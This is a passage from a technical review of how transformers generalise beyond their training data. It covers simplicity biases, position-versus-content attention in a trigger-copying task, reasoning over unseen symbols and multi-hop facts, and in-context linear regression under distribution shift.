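Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how attention works. One attention layer can search the whole sequence for a 0, and restricting the search to the first 15 places would add complexity. They propose that transformers favour functions with short programs in a language designed to mirror transformer operations.

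Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because all 20 inputs matter to the target. In their experiments, a transformer almost recovered a product of four inputs, one of them frozen, when there were no other inputs. When they added a few irrelevant inputs, it soon learned the lower-degree product instead. The explanation is plausible, but they tested it on products, not on AND. The experiments also differ in that Zhou and colleagues used causal attention, only 16 different training inputs, and a model that predicts a token and cannot output a number like −3.

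Average sensitivity correctly predicts the result here. Among functions with outputs ±1 that fit the training data, the AND of all 20 bits has the lowest average sensitivity, 0.00004. The AND of the first 15 bits has an average sensitivity of 0.0009, and the min-degree interpolator has one of 15. But the difference between the two ANDs is so small that it may have little to do with what training selects. Neither measure accounts for both experiments, because when Abbe and colleagues left out the combination x₁ = x₂ = −1, their transformer learned nearly x₁ + x₂ − 1, as the degree rule predicts, and not the less sensitive alternative.

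### Simple functions and the true rule

A preference for low degree or low sensitivity helps on unfamiliar inputs only if the true rule is simple in the same sense. It can cause errors even when the training data would allow a model to find the true rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies training data with random errors in the inputs but not the labels. If each input bit flips with probability 0.1, the best prediction from the noisy inputs multiplies the weight of a single bit by 0.8 and that of a product of three bits by 0.51. The noise weakens high-degree terms most, so the best rule for noisy data is often less sensitive than the true one. Transformers generally failed to learn the true rule in such cases.

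Designers can sometimes counteract the preference if they know something about the target. In one of the three transformer tasks that Abbe and colleagues studied, the target stays the same under cyclic shifts of the inputs, but the min-degree interpolator does not. After they added a penalty for outputs that change when the inputs are shuffled, the error on held-out inputs fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

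It is less clear whether one set of preferences can suit many tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* by replacing the softmax and activation functions of a small transformer with curves that they tuned on held-out data for one task. They then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

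On each of eight algorithmic tasks, such as addition, copying and checking brackets, the architecture tuned for that task did much better than the standard one. The tuned architectures learned four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times as fast. For copying, Teney and colleagues trained the weights on sequences of up to 10 tokens and tuned the curves on sequences of up to 15. Accuracy on sequences of 16 to 20 tokens improved but remained imperfect.

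Few of these gains carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many of the tuned architectures did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for. On English text and code, the gains were smaller but transferred much better.

These experiments test the architecture's biases, not those of gradient descent. They are good evidence that a bias which helps with one algorithmic task can hurt on another, but they don't show that such conflicts are unavoidable, since Teney and colleagues never tuned one architecture for several tasks at once.

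## Position or content: how varied data decide what attention matches

In the sorted-list example, the first gradient step favoured the position rule partly because all the lists had the same length. Kawata and colleagues analysed their trigger task with training sequences of varying length. Both rules still fit every training example, but with enough variety, gradient training learns the rule that also works outside the training distribution.

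### Two ways to find the answer

The model must copy the token that followed the trigger the first time. If A is the trigger, one possible training sequence is

b f k A m d g h A

and the right prediction is m. The trigger comes from a small set of special tokens, and the filler and the answer are random ordinary tokens.

The two gaps of filler have the same length ℓ in every training sequence, so the answer is at position ℓ + 2, the middle of the 2ℓ + 3 tokens. In the example, ℓ is 3 and m is the fifth of nine tokens. In the sequence b A m f k d g h A, the gaps have different lengths. Attending to the middle position gives k, while an induction head attends to the token right after the earlier A and gives m.

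The model is a single softmax attention layer. Each token's vector has three parts, which encode its position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. The third part allows a single layer to match the trigger. In an ordinary transformer, an earlier layer has to supply the previous token's identity.

### The first gradient step

Training is one gradient step on the output-value matrix V, then one on the key-query matrix W. Both matrices start at zero, so every token in a sequence of length T initially gets an attention weight of 1/T. The right answer always appears in its sequence, while other ordinary tokens appear only by chance. The step on V therefore makes each token raise its own score as an answer and that of the token before it.

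The step on W then shifts attention towards tokens that favour the right answer. These are the answer itself and the token after it, whose vector records the answer as its predecessor. Because the answer differs from sequence to sequence, the updates that involve its identity are spread thinly over the whole vocabulary. The updates that accumulate involve the position of the answer and the fact that it follows the trigger. If we leave out the cross terms between position and identity, as Kawata and colleagues do when they explain the result, W is proportional to the sum of two terms:

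- The positional term links the last position of a sequence with gap ℓ to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3. Its strength is q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3), where q_ℓ is the probability of that gap in training.
- The matching term links each trigger, as the current token, to the same trigger as the previous token. Its strength is the sum of q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3) over all gaps, divided by the number of triggers r.

Each gap has its own positional entries, so varying the gap spreads the positional term over many weak entries. The matching entry for a trigger is the same for every gap, so it keeps its full strength. Adding triggers has the opposite effect because, with r triggers, only one sequence in r updates the matching entry for a given trigger, while every sequence of a given length updates the same positional entries.

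The table shows the attention scores on the test sequence b A m f k d g h A, up to a common factor.

| Gaps in training | Triggers | Score of k, in the middle | Score of m, after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 2 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 2 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 5 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

With a large step, even small differences in score decide where the attention goes. If the step multiplies these scores by 1,000, the lead of 0.02 in the second row becomes about 20, and m gets practically all the attention.

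Kawata and colleagues plotted the trained W for the first two cases, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. When the gap was always 3, W had a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a comparatively weak matching term. With gaps from 3 to 8, the matching term was dominant.

### The max-sum ratio

To measure how concentrated the gaps are, Kawata and colleagues define the max-sum ratio:

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ).

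Replacing 2ℓ + 3 with ℓ changes the ratio only by a constant factor. If the gap is always 3, R is 1. If it is uniform from 3 to 8, R is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/8), or about 0.27. Longer gaps also reduce the ratio, because the shortest sequences give the largest updates. For six equally likely gaps from 10 to 15, R is about 0.20.

The main theorem shows that the switch between the two mechanisms occurs when the ratio R is of order 1/r. If R is below a threshold of that order, the trained layer matches the trigger and generalises to sequences with unequal gaps. The layer gets at least one out-of-distribution sequence wrong if R is above a threshold of the same order. This second result is weaker because the proof constructs a single failing sequence, in which all the filler is the same token, and does not bound how often the layer fails.

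The theorem does not specify its constants. It also assumes gaps of at least 4 and a vocabulary much larger than the number of triggers, so the small examples above only illustrate the mechanism. A second version covers finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows as the fifth power of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 16 tokens, two triggers and a gap of 3, that is about 2.4 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the models behind the plotted matrices were trained on 8,192.

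### The cheapest training data

The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so Kawata and colleagues looked for the distribution of gaps with the smallest average ℓ² for which R is at most 1/r. The solution uses only the gaps from 1 to r, each with probability proportional to its length.

For three triggers, the gaps 1, 2 and 3 get probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Dividing each probability by its gap gives 1/6, so R is (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3, which equals the limit. With fewer than three different gaps, R could not be this low, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. The table compares this solution with the narrowest uniform distributions that start at 3 or 1 and satisfy the same limit.

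| Gaps in training | Max-sum ratio | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 3 to 7, equally likely | 0.31 | 27 |
| 1 to 11, equally likely | 0.33 | 46 |

Simply widening the range of gaps is inefficient if very short gaps remain common. With ten triggers, a uniform distribution of gaps starting at 1 would have to extend to 12,367 to satisfy the limit, but one starting at 10 can stop at 26.

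This calculation sets the unknown constant in the threshold to 1 and allows shorter gaps than the theorem does. It also counts only the computation per sequence, and Kawata and colleagues note that the best distribution may change if one also counts the number of sequences needed.

### Experiments with one and three layers

In the main experiments, Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model on gaps drawn uniformly from a range, and repeated this for every range within 3 to 15. They tested each model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. The total lengths of these sequences had all occurred in training, so the models could not fail just because a sequence was too long.

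Accuracy on these sequences tended to rise with the maximum gap. With more triggers, the models needed a wider range to succeed, as the theorem predicts.

The theory also predicts two kinds of error. The model may output the token in the middle of the sequence, or it may output the token at the position where the answer appeared in the shortest training sequences, whatever the length of the test sequence. The second error comes from the cross terms, which link the trigger directly to positions that often held the answer, and is especially likely when there are few triggers. Both errors occurred, and became rarer as the maximum gap increased. The counts slightly overstate the use of shortcuts, because they include cases where the token at the shortcut position happened to be the right answer.

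Kawata and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on a three-layer transformer with separate key and query matrices, feedforward layers and residual connections. They trained all its parameters together with AdamW, and the token vectors no longer included the previous token. Wider ranges of gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both kinds of error, but the transition was less sharp.

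This is good evidence that the effect of variety does not depend on the special embedding or on training with a single step, but it is weaker evidence for the exact threshold. The experiment had only one trigger, so it could not test how the threshold depends on the number of triggers. Training also stopped once accuracy on ordinary sequences exceeded 90%, and some models might have changed mechanism if trained for longer.

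### Longer training and random guessing

The theorem describes the layer after one large step on each matrix. Its proof requires the step on V to be small enough that the predictions stay almost uniform, and the step on W to be large enough that attention becomes sharp. The theorem does not establish where ordinary training with many small steps would end.

The margin results suggest a similar answer for long training, with one difference. Suppose W has a positional entry of size a for each of K sequence lengths and a matching entry of size b for each of r triggers. In training, the answer outscores most other tokens by a + b. The smallest norm for a margin of 1 minimises Ka² + rb² subject to a + b = 1, so

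a = r/(K + r) and b = K/(K + r).

Matching is therefore stronger when there are more lengths than triggers. For gaps from 3 to 8 and two triggers, a is 0.25 and b is 0.75. But the margin depends only on which gaps occur, while the max-sum ratio depends on how often they occur. If 99% of the training sequences had a gap of 3 and the rest had gaps from 4 to 8, the first step would favour the middle position and the maximum margin would favour the trigger. Training might then switch from the position to the trigger, perhaps very slowly.

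Random guessing could also favour the matching rule when gaps vary. Suppose we draw the entries of W at random, as in the volume comparison for sorted lists, using either only the positional entries or only the matching ones. With 16 tokens and two triggers, the matching rule fits every training sequence in about one draw out of 225. The positional rule fits every sequence in one draw out of 9 if the gap is always 3, but in one out of 6.2 million if the gap varies from 3 to 8.

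A larger vocabulary distinguishes the two explanations. With 10,000 tokens, the matching rule takes about 100 million draws, so guessing would favour the positional rule even with varied gaps. The gradient step would still favour matching, because its two main terms do not depend on vocabulary size. On this rough comparison, volume alone cannot explain the preference for the trigger.

### Relative positions

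The positional shortcut in this task depends on absolute positions, because the model must link each final position separately to the corresponding middle. Kawata and colleagues do not establish which shortcuts can arise with relative positions. In rotary encoding, for example, positions affect attention scores only through the distance between two tokens.

With a gap of 3, the answer is four places before the final trigger, and with a gap of 4 it is five places before. Both sequences contain tokens at both distances. A single layer that used only distance would have to rank distance 4 above distance 5 for the first sequence and below it for the second, which is impossible. Two different gaps would therefore rule out the positional shortcut in such a layer. A deeper model might still infer the length of the sequence and find the middle.

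In other tasks, position is the correct rule. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained one-layer models to copy the token a fixed number of places back. With rotary encoding, average attention peaked at the correct distance in every run and at every length they tested. A preference for content would not help here, so whether position or content is better depends on the task. The same is true of the choice between relative and absolute positions.

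### Other properties of the training data

Whether a model learns an algorithm or a shortcut can depend on whether its training examples are within its capacity, as well as on how varied they are. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues study models that must decide whether points in a network are connected. A simplified transformer with L layers can solve this for networks whose diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between two points, is at most 3ᴸ. They prove that whether training finds the algorithm depends on whether most training networks are within this limit. Adding many networks with a diameter above 9 could therefore prevent a two-layer model from learning the algorithm, even though it makes the data more varied.

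Removing a correlation from the data is a more direct remedy than varying the gaps. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) studies search models that represent queries and documents as vectors. It explains position bias as a shortcut that models learn when the relevant passage tends to appear in the same part of the training documents. Balanced training data make position useless for the task. In the trigger task, by contrast, the middle position is right on every training example, however much the gaps vary.

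Models trained on unbalanced data can still abandon a shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), 77% of small transformers with two layers and two heads overcame a fixed-position shortcut when the data were highly imbalanced. The proposed explanation is that the model learns the shortcut so quickly that the shortcut saturates, and an opposing gradient then displaces it. This could not happen in the same way in the trigger task, because no training example there contradicts the shortcut.

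Little work has explored how training data influence such mechanisms in language models. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) examines how position encodings affect retrieval from the prompt, but leaves the role of the training distribution to future work.

### An earlier model of positional and semantic attention

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, studied a similar competition between matching by position and matching by content, using a different kind of data. Each input consists of two random Gaussian tokens. The target mixes them with weights that depend partly on their content and partly on their positions. A number ω between 0 and 1 sets the positional share. The model is one attention layer with a single weight vector that serves as both key and query.

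They calculated the minima of the training loss, which includes an explicit penalty on the weights, when the token dimension d and the number of examples n are both very large. They found two main minima. At the positional one, the weights align with the position vectors and not with the direction that matters for content. At the semantic one, the reverse is true. Over a sizeable range of ω, the positional minimum has the lower loss when n/d is below a threshold, and the semantic minimum does above it. The threshold rises with ω because a larger ω gives the content less influence on the target, which makes the content harder to detect.

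In the example with ω = 0.3, a simpler linear layer that mixes tokens by position alone had a lower test error than attention below the threshold. Attention did better only after it had enough data to use the tokens' content.

More data favour content in both models, but for different reasons. In the trigger task, the variety of gaps decides which of two perfect rules the layer learns, even with unlimited examples. In the model by Cui and colleagues, more examples from the same distribution change which of two imperfect solutions has the lower loss. Their test data also come from the training distribution, so the result does not concern generalisation outside it.

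It also doesn't show which minimum training will reach. Cui and colleagues had to start gradient descent close to each minimum to find it. From random starting weights, gradient descent either reached one of them or got stuck elsewhere.

Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues analysed training from random weights for a closely related model in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025). They kept the weights at a fixed length. For a certain setting of the target's positional part, the theory predicts that training reaches the positional minimum instead of the semantic one when ω exceeds about 0.64. At ω = 0.67 the semantic minimum still has the lower loss, but the steepest direction from the start leads towards the positional one. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions and 64 runs for each value of ω agreed well with the prediction, although the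 switch was gradual and some runs above the threshold still reached the semantic minimum. Each training step used a new example, so a shortage of data cannot explain the positional solution.

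## Unseen symbols and new combinations of known parts

Some tasks require a model that has learned to match a trigger to apply that relation to symbols absent from training. Others use familiar symbols but require the model to chain two facts that were never combined in training. An attention layer treats all positions alike, which helps with new symbols. Chaining facts is often harder because one layer has to use another layer's output.

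### Template tasks

*When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies rules that depend only on how symbols relate to each other. It defines each task by templates with placeholders. In the simplest task, the template αα has label 1 and αβ has label −1, where α and β stand for any two different symbols. The training strings might be AA, BB, AB and BA, and the test strings CC and CD. In another task, a short program assigns 1 to one variable and −1 to another, then prints one of them. The label is the printed value, and the test programs use new variable names.

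They proved that a fully connected network, which has no attention, cannot learn such rules if each place in the string has its own block of input entries and a single 1 marks the symbol there. The entries for C are 0 throughout training, so the weights attached to them keep their random starting values. The weights for C in the first place are then as unrelated to those for C in the second place as to those for D in the second place. Averaged over random starts, the network gives CC and CD the same output, so its expected squared error on at least one of them is 1 or more, no better than always answering 0. More training data doesn't help, and the result holds for SGD, Adam and gradient flow.

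The proof depends on this input format. If symbols have overlapping vectors, training on some changes the response to others. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that fully connected networks can learn to tell same from different with few examples if training substantially changes their internal representations. So the theorem does not show that only attention can do this.

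A transformer has an advantage because it gives a symbol the same vector at every position. Suppose a head attends equally to both symbols in a two-symbol input, and each symbol's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The average for CC is C's vector, with squared length 1, while the average for CD has two entries of ½ and squared length ½. Later layers can use this difference whichever symbols are involved. The templates αβα and αββ have averages of equal length, so telling them apart requires heads that give different positions different weights.

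### What the proof for transformers covers

Boix-Adserà and colleagues' main theorem says that, with high probability, a one-layer transformer's error on any string that matches a training template is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is a small failure probability and C depends on the task but not on n or ρ. The number ρ measures variety. It is one divided by the highest probability with which any particular symbol fills a placeholder. If the two symbols in αβ come uniformly from 100 possibilities, each appears in 2% of the strings and ρ is 50. Halving the second term takes 400 symbols.

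The theorem covers any finite set of templates, provided no two match the same string, but it assumes an unusual training setup. Training changes only the last layer, so the attention weights keep their random starting values. The network is also infinitely wide, and the loss includes an explicit penalty on the weights. The proof therefore shows that random attention provides features that generalise to new symbols, and that a small-norm combination of these features implements the rule. It doesn't show that gradient descent trains the attention layer to compare symbols.

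In experiments, training only the last layer produced generalisation to new symbols, but it needed more examples and more passes through the data than training the whole model. Learned attention probably helps in a way the theorem doesn't cover. Even when the whole model was trained, transformers needed surprisingly many examples for such simple tasks.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced the key-query matrix W with W + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is one trainable number per head. This adds a times the dot product of token and query to every attention score. The change cut the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten.

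The earlier two-by-two example shows why. After training on a single sequence, W gave the two tokens equal scores for the query (0, 1). If a is trainable too, the smallest-norm solution splits the required margin of 1 equally between a and two entries of W. With a = 1/3, the token (0, 1) now scores 1/3 higher than the other token for this query. Suppose instead that n different symbols each serve once as the query, with a matching right token and one wrong token. All n sequences then contribute to a, while only one contributes to each entry of W, and the solution has a = n/(n + 2). With ten symbols, the margin for a new symbol is 0.83.

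### When the answer is itself a new symbol

To output C, a model must do more than recognise that C equals C. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested this with the simplest possible task, repeating a single input symbol. There is only one token to attend to, so success depends entirely on the output-value matrix.

A theorem shows that, at the start of training, the improvement in loss on an unseen symbol vanishes as the token dimension grows, even though the training loss falls. This happens because each update to the output-value matrix involves the vectors of training symbols, and in high dimensions a new symbol's random vector is almost at right angles to all of them. The theorem covers only the first moments of training, but in experiments with dimensions from 64 to 4,096, the fully trained models also got worse at copying unseen symbols as the dimension grew.

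Adding bI to the output-value matrix solved the problem, where b is one more trainable number per head. The identity matrix copies any vector, so a model that learns to copy A also learns to copy D. The two additions gave GPT-2 288 extra parameters on top of its 117 million, and reduced its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.0 to 60.5 on a small collection of Wikipedia text and from 16.8 to 16.4 on a larger one. Some heads in the pretrained GPT-2 already have strong diagonals, so ordinary training can evidently produce something similar given enough varied text.

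### In-context recall

The recall task described earlier combines both requirements, since the model must find the token that followed a trigger and then output it. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning*, proved that a trained one-layer model can do this even for tokens that were never the answer in training. With a vocabulary of N tokens and step size η, the probability of the right answer reaches one half after at most ln(N)/η steps. For one trigger, 60 tokens and a step size of 0.1, the bound is 41 steps.

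But the model can hardly learn any other rule, because the output-value matrix is fixed to copy and the key-query matrix has only one trainable number per trigger, which sets the strength of the match. The theorem also assumes linear attention, without softmax.

When Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang trained the matrices freely, none of the six ordinary models generalised to unseen answers, although four reached zero loss on the noiseless version of the task. Freeing only the key-query matrix was enough to cause this failure. In one constructed case, they proved that gradient descent moves this matrix in a direction whose cosine similarity with the pure matching rule is only 0.58.

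They conclude that gradient descent is not naturally biased towards this kind of generalisation, but these data do not support so general a conclusion. The experiments used only four possible answers, and the filler never contained any of them. A model could therefore fit every training sentence by detecting which of the four words was present, without using the trigger. Kawata and colleagues drew the answers and the filler from the same tokens, and in their task the first gradient step could favour matching. The failure is good evidence that a one-layer model does not learn the general rule when detecting one of four words is enough to fit the training data, but it is weak evidence about tasks with more varied answers.

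### Two layers that share a subspace

An ordinary transformer needs two layers to form an induction head. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) studied how this happens in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. Their training sequences have 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, and some tokens are much more common than others. A random segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurs twice in each sequence, and the model must predict the second copy token by token. In the test sequences, all tokens are equally common and the repeated segment has 25 tokens.

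A model with one attention layer learned only which tokens were common. A model with two layers of one head each did the same until around step 2,000, when its errors dropped sharply on both the training distribution and the test sequences.

Suppose the sequence contains A B C and later A B. The trained model predicts C in three steps:

1. At C, the first layer attends to the previous token and adds a transformed copy of B's vector to C's own.
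2. At the final B, the second layer looks for tokens that carry such a copy of B, and finds C.
3. The second layer copies C.

The second step works only if the second layer reads from the same directions that the first layer writes to. Song and colleagues compared the ten main directions of the first layer's output-value matrix with those of the second layer's key-query matrix. The two subspaces were about as unrelated as random ones until the errors dropped, when they became closely aligned. The product of the two matrices also developed a strong diagonal, so it acts roughly like a multiple of the identity, the same structure that the parameter a supplies directly.

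The variety of training segments mattered here too. When the repeated segments came from a fixed pool, reducing the pool from 1,000 segments to 750 slowed learning, and with fewer than 740 the model did not learn to copy within 20,000 steps. With small pools it memorised the segments instead, though some of these models might have generalised later. The test used familiar tokens in unfamiliar proportions, so it is weaker evidence about new symbols than the template tasks.

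### Altering the subspace in pretrained models

To see whether large models work the same way, Song and colleagues ran them on repeated random tokens to identify induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token. They extracted the main directions of the induction heads' key-query matrices and called the result a bridge subspace. It had 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of all dimensions in the other models.

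They then edited a quarter of all attention heads. Accuracy at copying random tokens fell slightly when these heads could use only the bridge subspace to compute attention, and heavily when they could use everything except that subspace. In GPT-2, exchanging key-query matrices among the induction heads did little damage, but replacing them with matrices from random other heads did a lot. Many heads thus appear to share a set of directions, which is why one head can read what several others write.

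Removing whole induction heads showed how much models rely on them for unfamiliar prompts. In one task, the model must work out from a short story which of two people receives an object. Models did nearly as well without 50 of their induction heads when the people had ordinary names, but when arbitrary symbols replaced the names, accuracy fell much more than it did after removing 50 random heads. Models also rely on induction heads for ordinary school mathematics problems. In Llama2-70B, removing 250 induction heads reduced accuracy on these problems from 59% to 1%, while removing random heads reduced it to 50%.

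These interventions are strong evidence about how trained models combine layers, but they do not explain why gradient descent aligned the subspaces. Copying is also an easy case, because the second layer does not need to store any facts.

### Comparison and composition

Suppose a model has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To say directly when Barack's wife was born, it has to identify Michelle, the bridge between the two facts, and then retrieve her birth year. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of two-step reasoning with 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts. Training included all the facts, but the two-step questions in training combined only 38,000 of them. The strictest test asked two-step questions that combined pairs of the remaining 2,000.

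In one run, an eight-layer transformer fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions about the 38,000 facts, but after about 50 times as many steps it answered nearly all of them. It showed no progress on the 2,000 held-out facts, even after 2 million steps.

In a second task, the model had to compare two entities, for example by age. The same kind of model, again after long training, succeeded even on facts that had never been part of a training comparison.

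Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the model stores facts. They decoded the vectors in each layer and replaced individual vectors with ones from other inputs to see which affected the answer. For two-step questions, the lower layers find the bridge and the upper layers look up the second fact. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of each fact used in the second step, and nothing in training leads them to store the 2,000 held-out facts. For comparisons, the lower layers look up both ages at once, at different positions, and the upper layers only compare the values.

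By a rough count, memorising everything in that run means storing 313,600 items: 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-step training examples. The two-step mechanism needs the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and at most 38,000 copies in the upper ones, or at most 78,000 items in total. Answering questions about the held-out facts as well would take another 2,000 copies, which would not reduce the training loss. The preference for economical solutions that moves the model away from memorising therefore also favours leaving those copies out. Wang and colleagues attribute the move to both implicit bias and weight decay. Stronger weight decay made it faster, so implicit bias alone does not explain it.

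### Using the same layers twice

If the upper and lower layers share their weights, the model can use one copy of each fact for both steps. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between the first four and last four layers produced correct answers about held-out facts, though much later in training than for the other facts.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on nearly the same task, using a model that runs a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. When the block ran once, the model never combined held-out facts correctly. It learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs when the block ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as running the block twice, never learned to do so. It often found the bridge for held-out facts but failed at the second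 step, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

Sharing weights does not guarantee that a model can combine facts it learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took models with shared weights that had already learned to combine held-out facts and trained them on 2,000 new ones. The models could often use a new fact immediately in the first step. When they needed one in the second step, they found the bridge but still failed, unless they got much more training or many more examples of combinations. A likely reason is that the model represents the bridge differently as an intermediate result than as an input word, so a fact attached to one form isn't automatically available from the other.

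He and colleagues also showed that high accuracy can be misleading. When they added training questions that used each held-out fact only in the second step, the model learned to answer the test questions without reliably finding the bridge. It later failed to combine new facts with old ones.

### Teaching the model that the bridge is one thing

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data instead. They trained models only on single facts, a → b and b → c, and on examples in which the model repeats b. With this change, the models answered the untrained question a → c almost perfectly when each subject had one such answer.

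Their explanation uses the nuclear norm, which also let a model infer that Raul speaks French. In a simplified version, the rows of a matrix stand for the inputs a and b, and its columns for the outputs b and c. The single facts give [[1, ?], [?, 1]], and the nuclear norm is 2 whether the gaps are both 0 or both 1. An example that repeats b fills the bottom-left gap with 1, and the norm is then smallest when the link from a to c is also 1. Lin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a one-layer model with uniform attention, in the simplest version of the task and with many entities. They also proved that the minimum-norm solution fails without the repetition examples. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in another simplified model, because without them the vectors for a and b stay nearly at right angles.

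The one-layer model maps a directly to c without retrieving b. This mapping does not record which relation leads to which answer, and accuracy on questions not seen in training fell steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of relations per subject from one to nine. GPT-2 and three newer architectures showed the same decline. In GPT-2, smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay restored much of the accuracy and brought the internal vectors for "a's relation" and b closer together.

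### Reuse by design and reuse through training

Every attention layer applies the same matrices at every position. This is why comparison generalises in an ordinary transformer. A fact stored in the lower layers is available for either of the two entities, even one that no training comparison mentioned. Different layers do not share matrices unless the designer makes them, and training on Wang and colleagues' task did not favour storing every fact twice, which would have had a similar effect.

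When the layers share weights, the model needs only one copy of the facts, but training must still make the first step's output usable as the second step's input. Song and colleagues' two-layer model learned a similar alignment without shared weights, because its training sequences repeatedly required the same match for different tokens. New symbols pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The parameters a and b apply to every symbol by construction. An unrestricted matrix can instead fit each training symbol separately, leaving the entries for a new symbol at their starting values.

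## New inputs and new tasks in the prompt

In-context learning adds a step to handling new symbols, because the model must first work out the rule from solved examples in its prompt. Researchers often study this with linear regression, where they can calculate the ideal answer and change the inputs, the rule and the number of examples separately.

### Regression in a prompt

Each prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) followed by a query x. Each label is w·x, sometimes with added noise, where w is a hidden weight vector drawn at random for each prompt. The model must predict the query's label. If the examples are (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −1, with no noise, then w is (3, −1), and the right answer for the query (2, 1) is 5.

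Test prompts can differ from training prompts in the distribution of the inputs x (an input shift), in the distribution of w (a task shift) or in the number of examples. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples before it.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras, Liang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on such prompts. On linear functions not seen in training, the models predicted about as well as least squares, the standard method of linear regression. They also coped with some changes in the inputs and with queries unlike the examples. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), the models still worked when the inputs lay in a random ten-dimensional subspace, but got worse when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others.

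*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) explains much of this pattern for a single layer of linear attention trained by gradient flow. Suppose the training inputs have mean zero and covariance Λ. The layer in effect averages yx over the examples, which gives roughly Λw, and then multiplies by Λ⁻¹ to recover w. This works for any w and any query, so predictions stay accurate under task shifts and query shifts. But Λ⁻¹ is fixed in the trained weights, so if the test inputs are twice as large, their covariance is 4Λ and the predictions are four times too large. Least squares avoids this error because it computes the covariance from the prompt.

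The guarantee also requires long prompts in training and at test time. In short training prompts, the average of yx is a noisy estimate, so the layer learns to shrink it. With d independent input entries of variance 1, no label noise and N examples per training prompt, the best shrinkage factor is N/(N + d + 1). For nine entries and 40 examples, the factor is 0.8, so the predictions would be 20% too small even if the test prompt had unlimited examples.

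Training on more varied data can make a transformer less sensitive to input shifts. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gave each training prompt its own randomly drawn variance for every input entry, and the trained transformer handled new input distributions better. This is probably because no single stored Λ⁻¹ suits all of these prompts, much as no single middle position suited all gaps in the trigger task.

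### Softmax attention on new features

*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, by Deng, Lin and colleagues, analyses softmax attention under a shift in the inputs. The training inputs are K features v₁, …, v_K, all vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Every prompt contains each feature equally often, and the query is one of them. The layer outputs the attention-weighted average of the labels, so it answers correctly if it attends only to examples whose input equals the query. The test prompts use K other features u₁, …, u_K, also of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The distribution of w stays the same.

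For a query u_k, the α-type weight α_k = u_k'Wu_k is the score of examples that match the query, and the β-type weight β_nk = u_n'Wu_k is the score of examples with another feature u_n. Softmax turns these scores into attention shares, and a_k is the share on the feature that matches the query.

Deng and colleagues worked out both weights for a layer trained by gradient descent from W = 0. Let Pu be the part of u that lies in the space spanned by the training features, and let v̄ = (v₁ + … + v_K)/√K be their average direction. Then

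α_k = c(‖Pu_k‖² − (u_k·v̄)²),

β_nk = c(Pu_n·Pu_k − (u_n·v̄)(u_k·v̄)).

On training queries, the right feature outscores each wrong one by c, which grows during training. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared error for the query u_k is (1 − a_k)² plus the sum of the squared attention shares of the other features.

The subtracted terms make the layer ignore the direction v̄. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, and every training feature has the same component along v̄, so that component cannot distinguish them. W starts at zero, and training never gives it any weight along v̄.

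With two features, we can choose test features that expose this gap:

u₁ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and u₂ = (v₁ − v₂)/√2.

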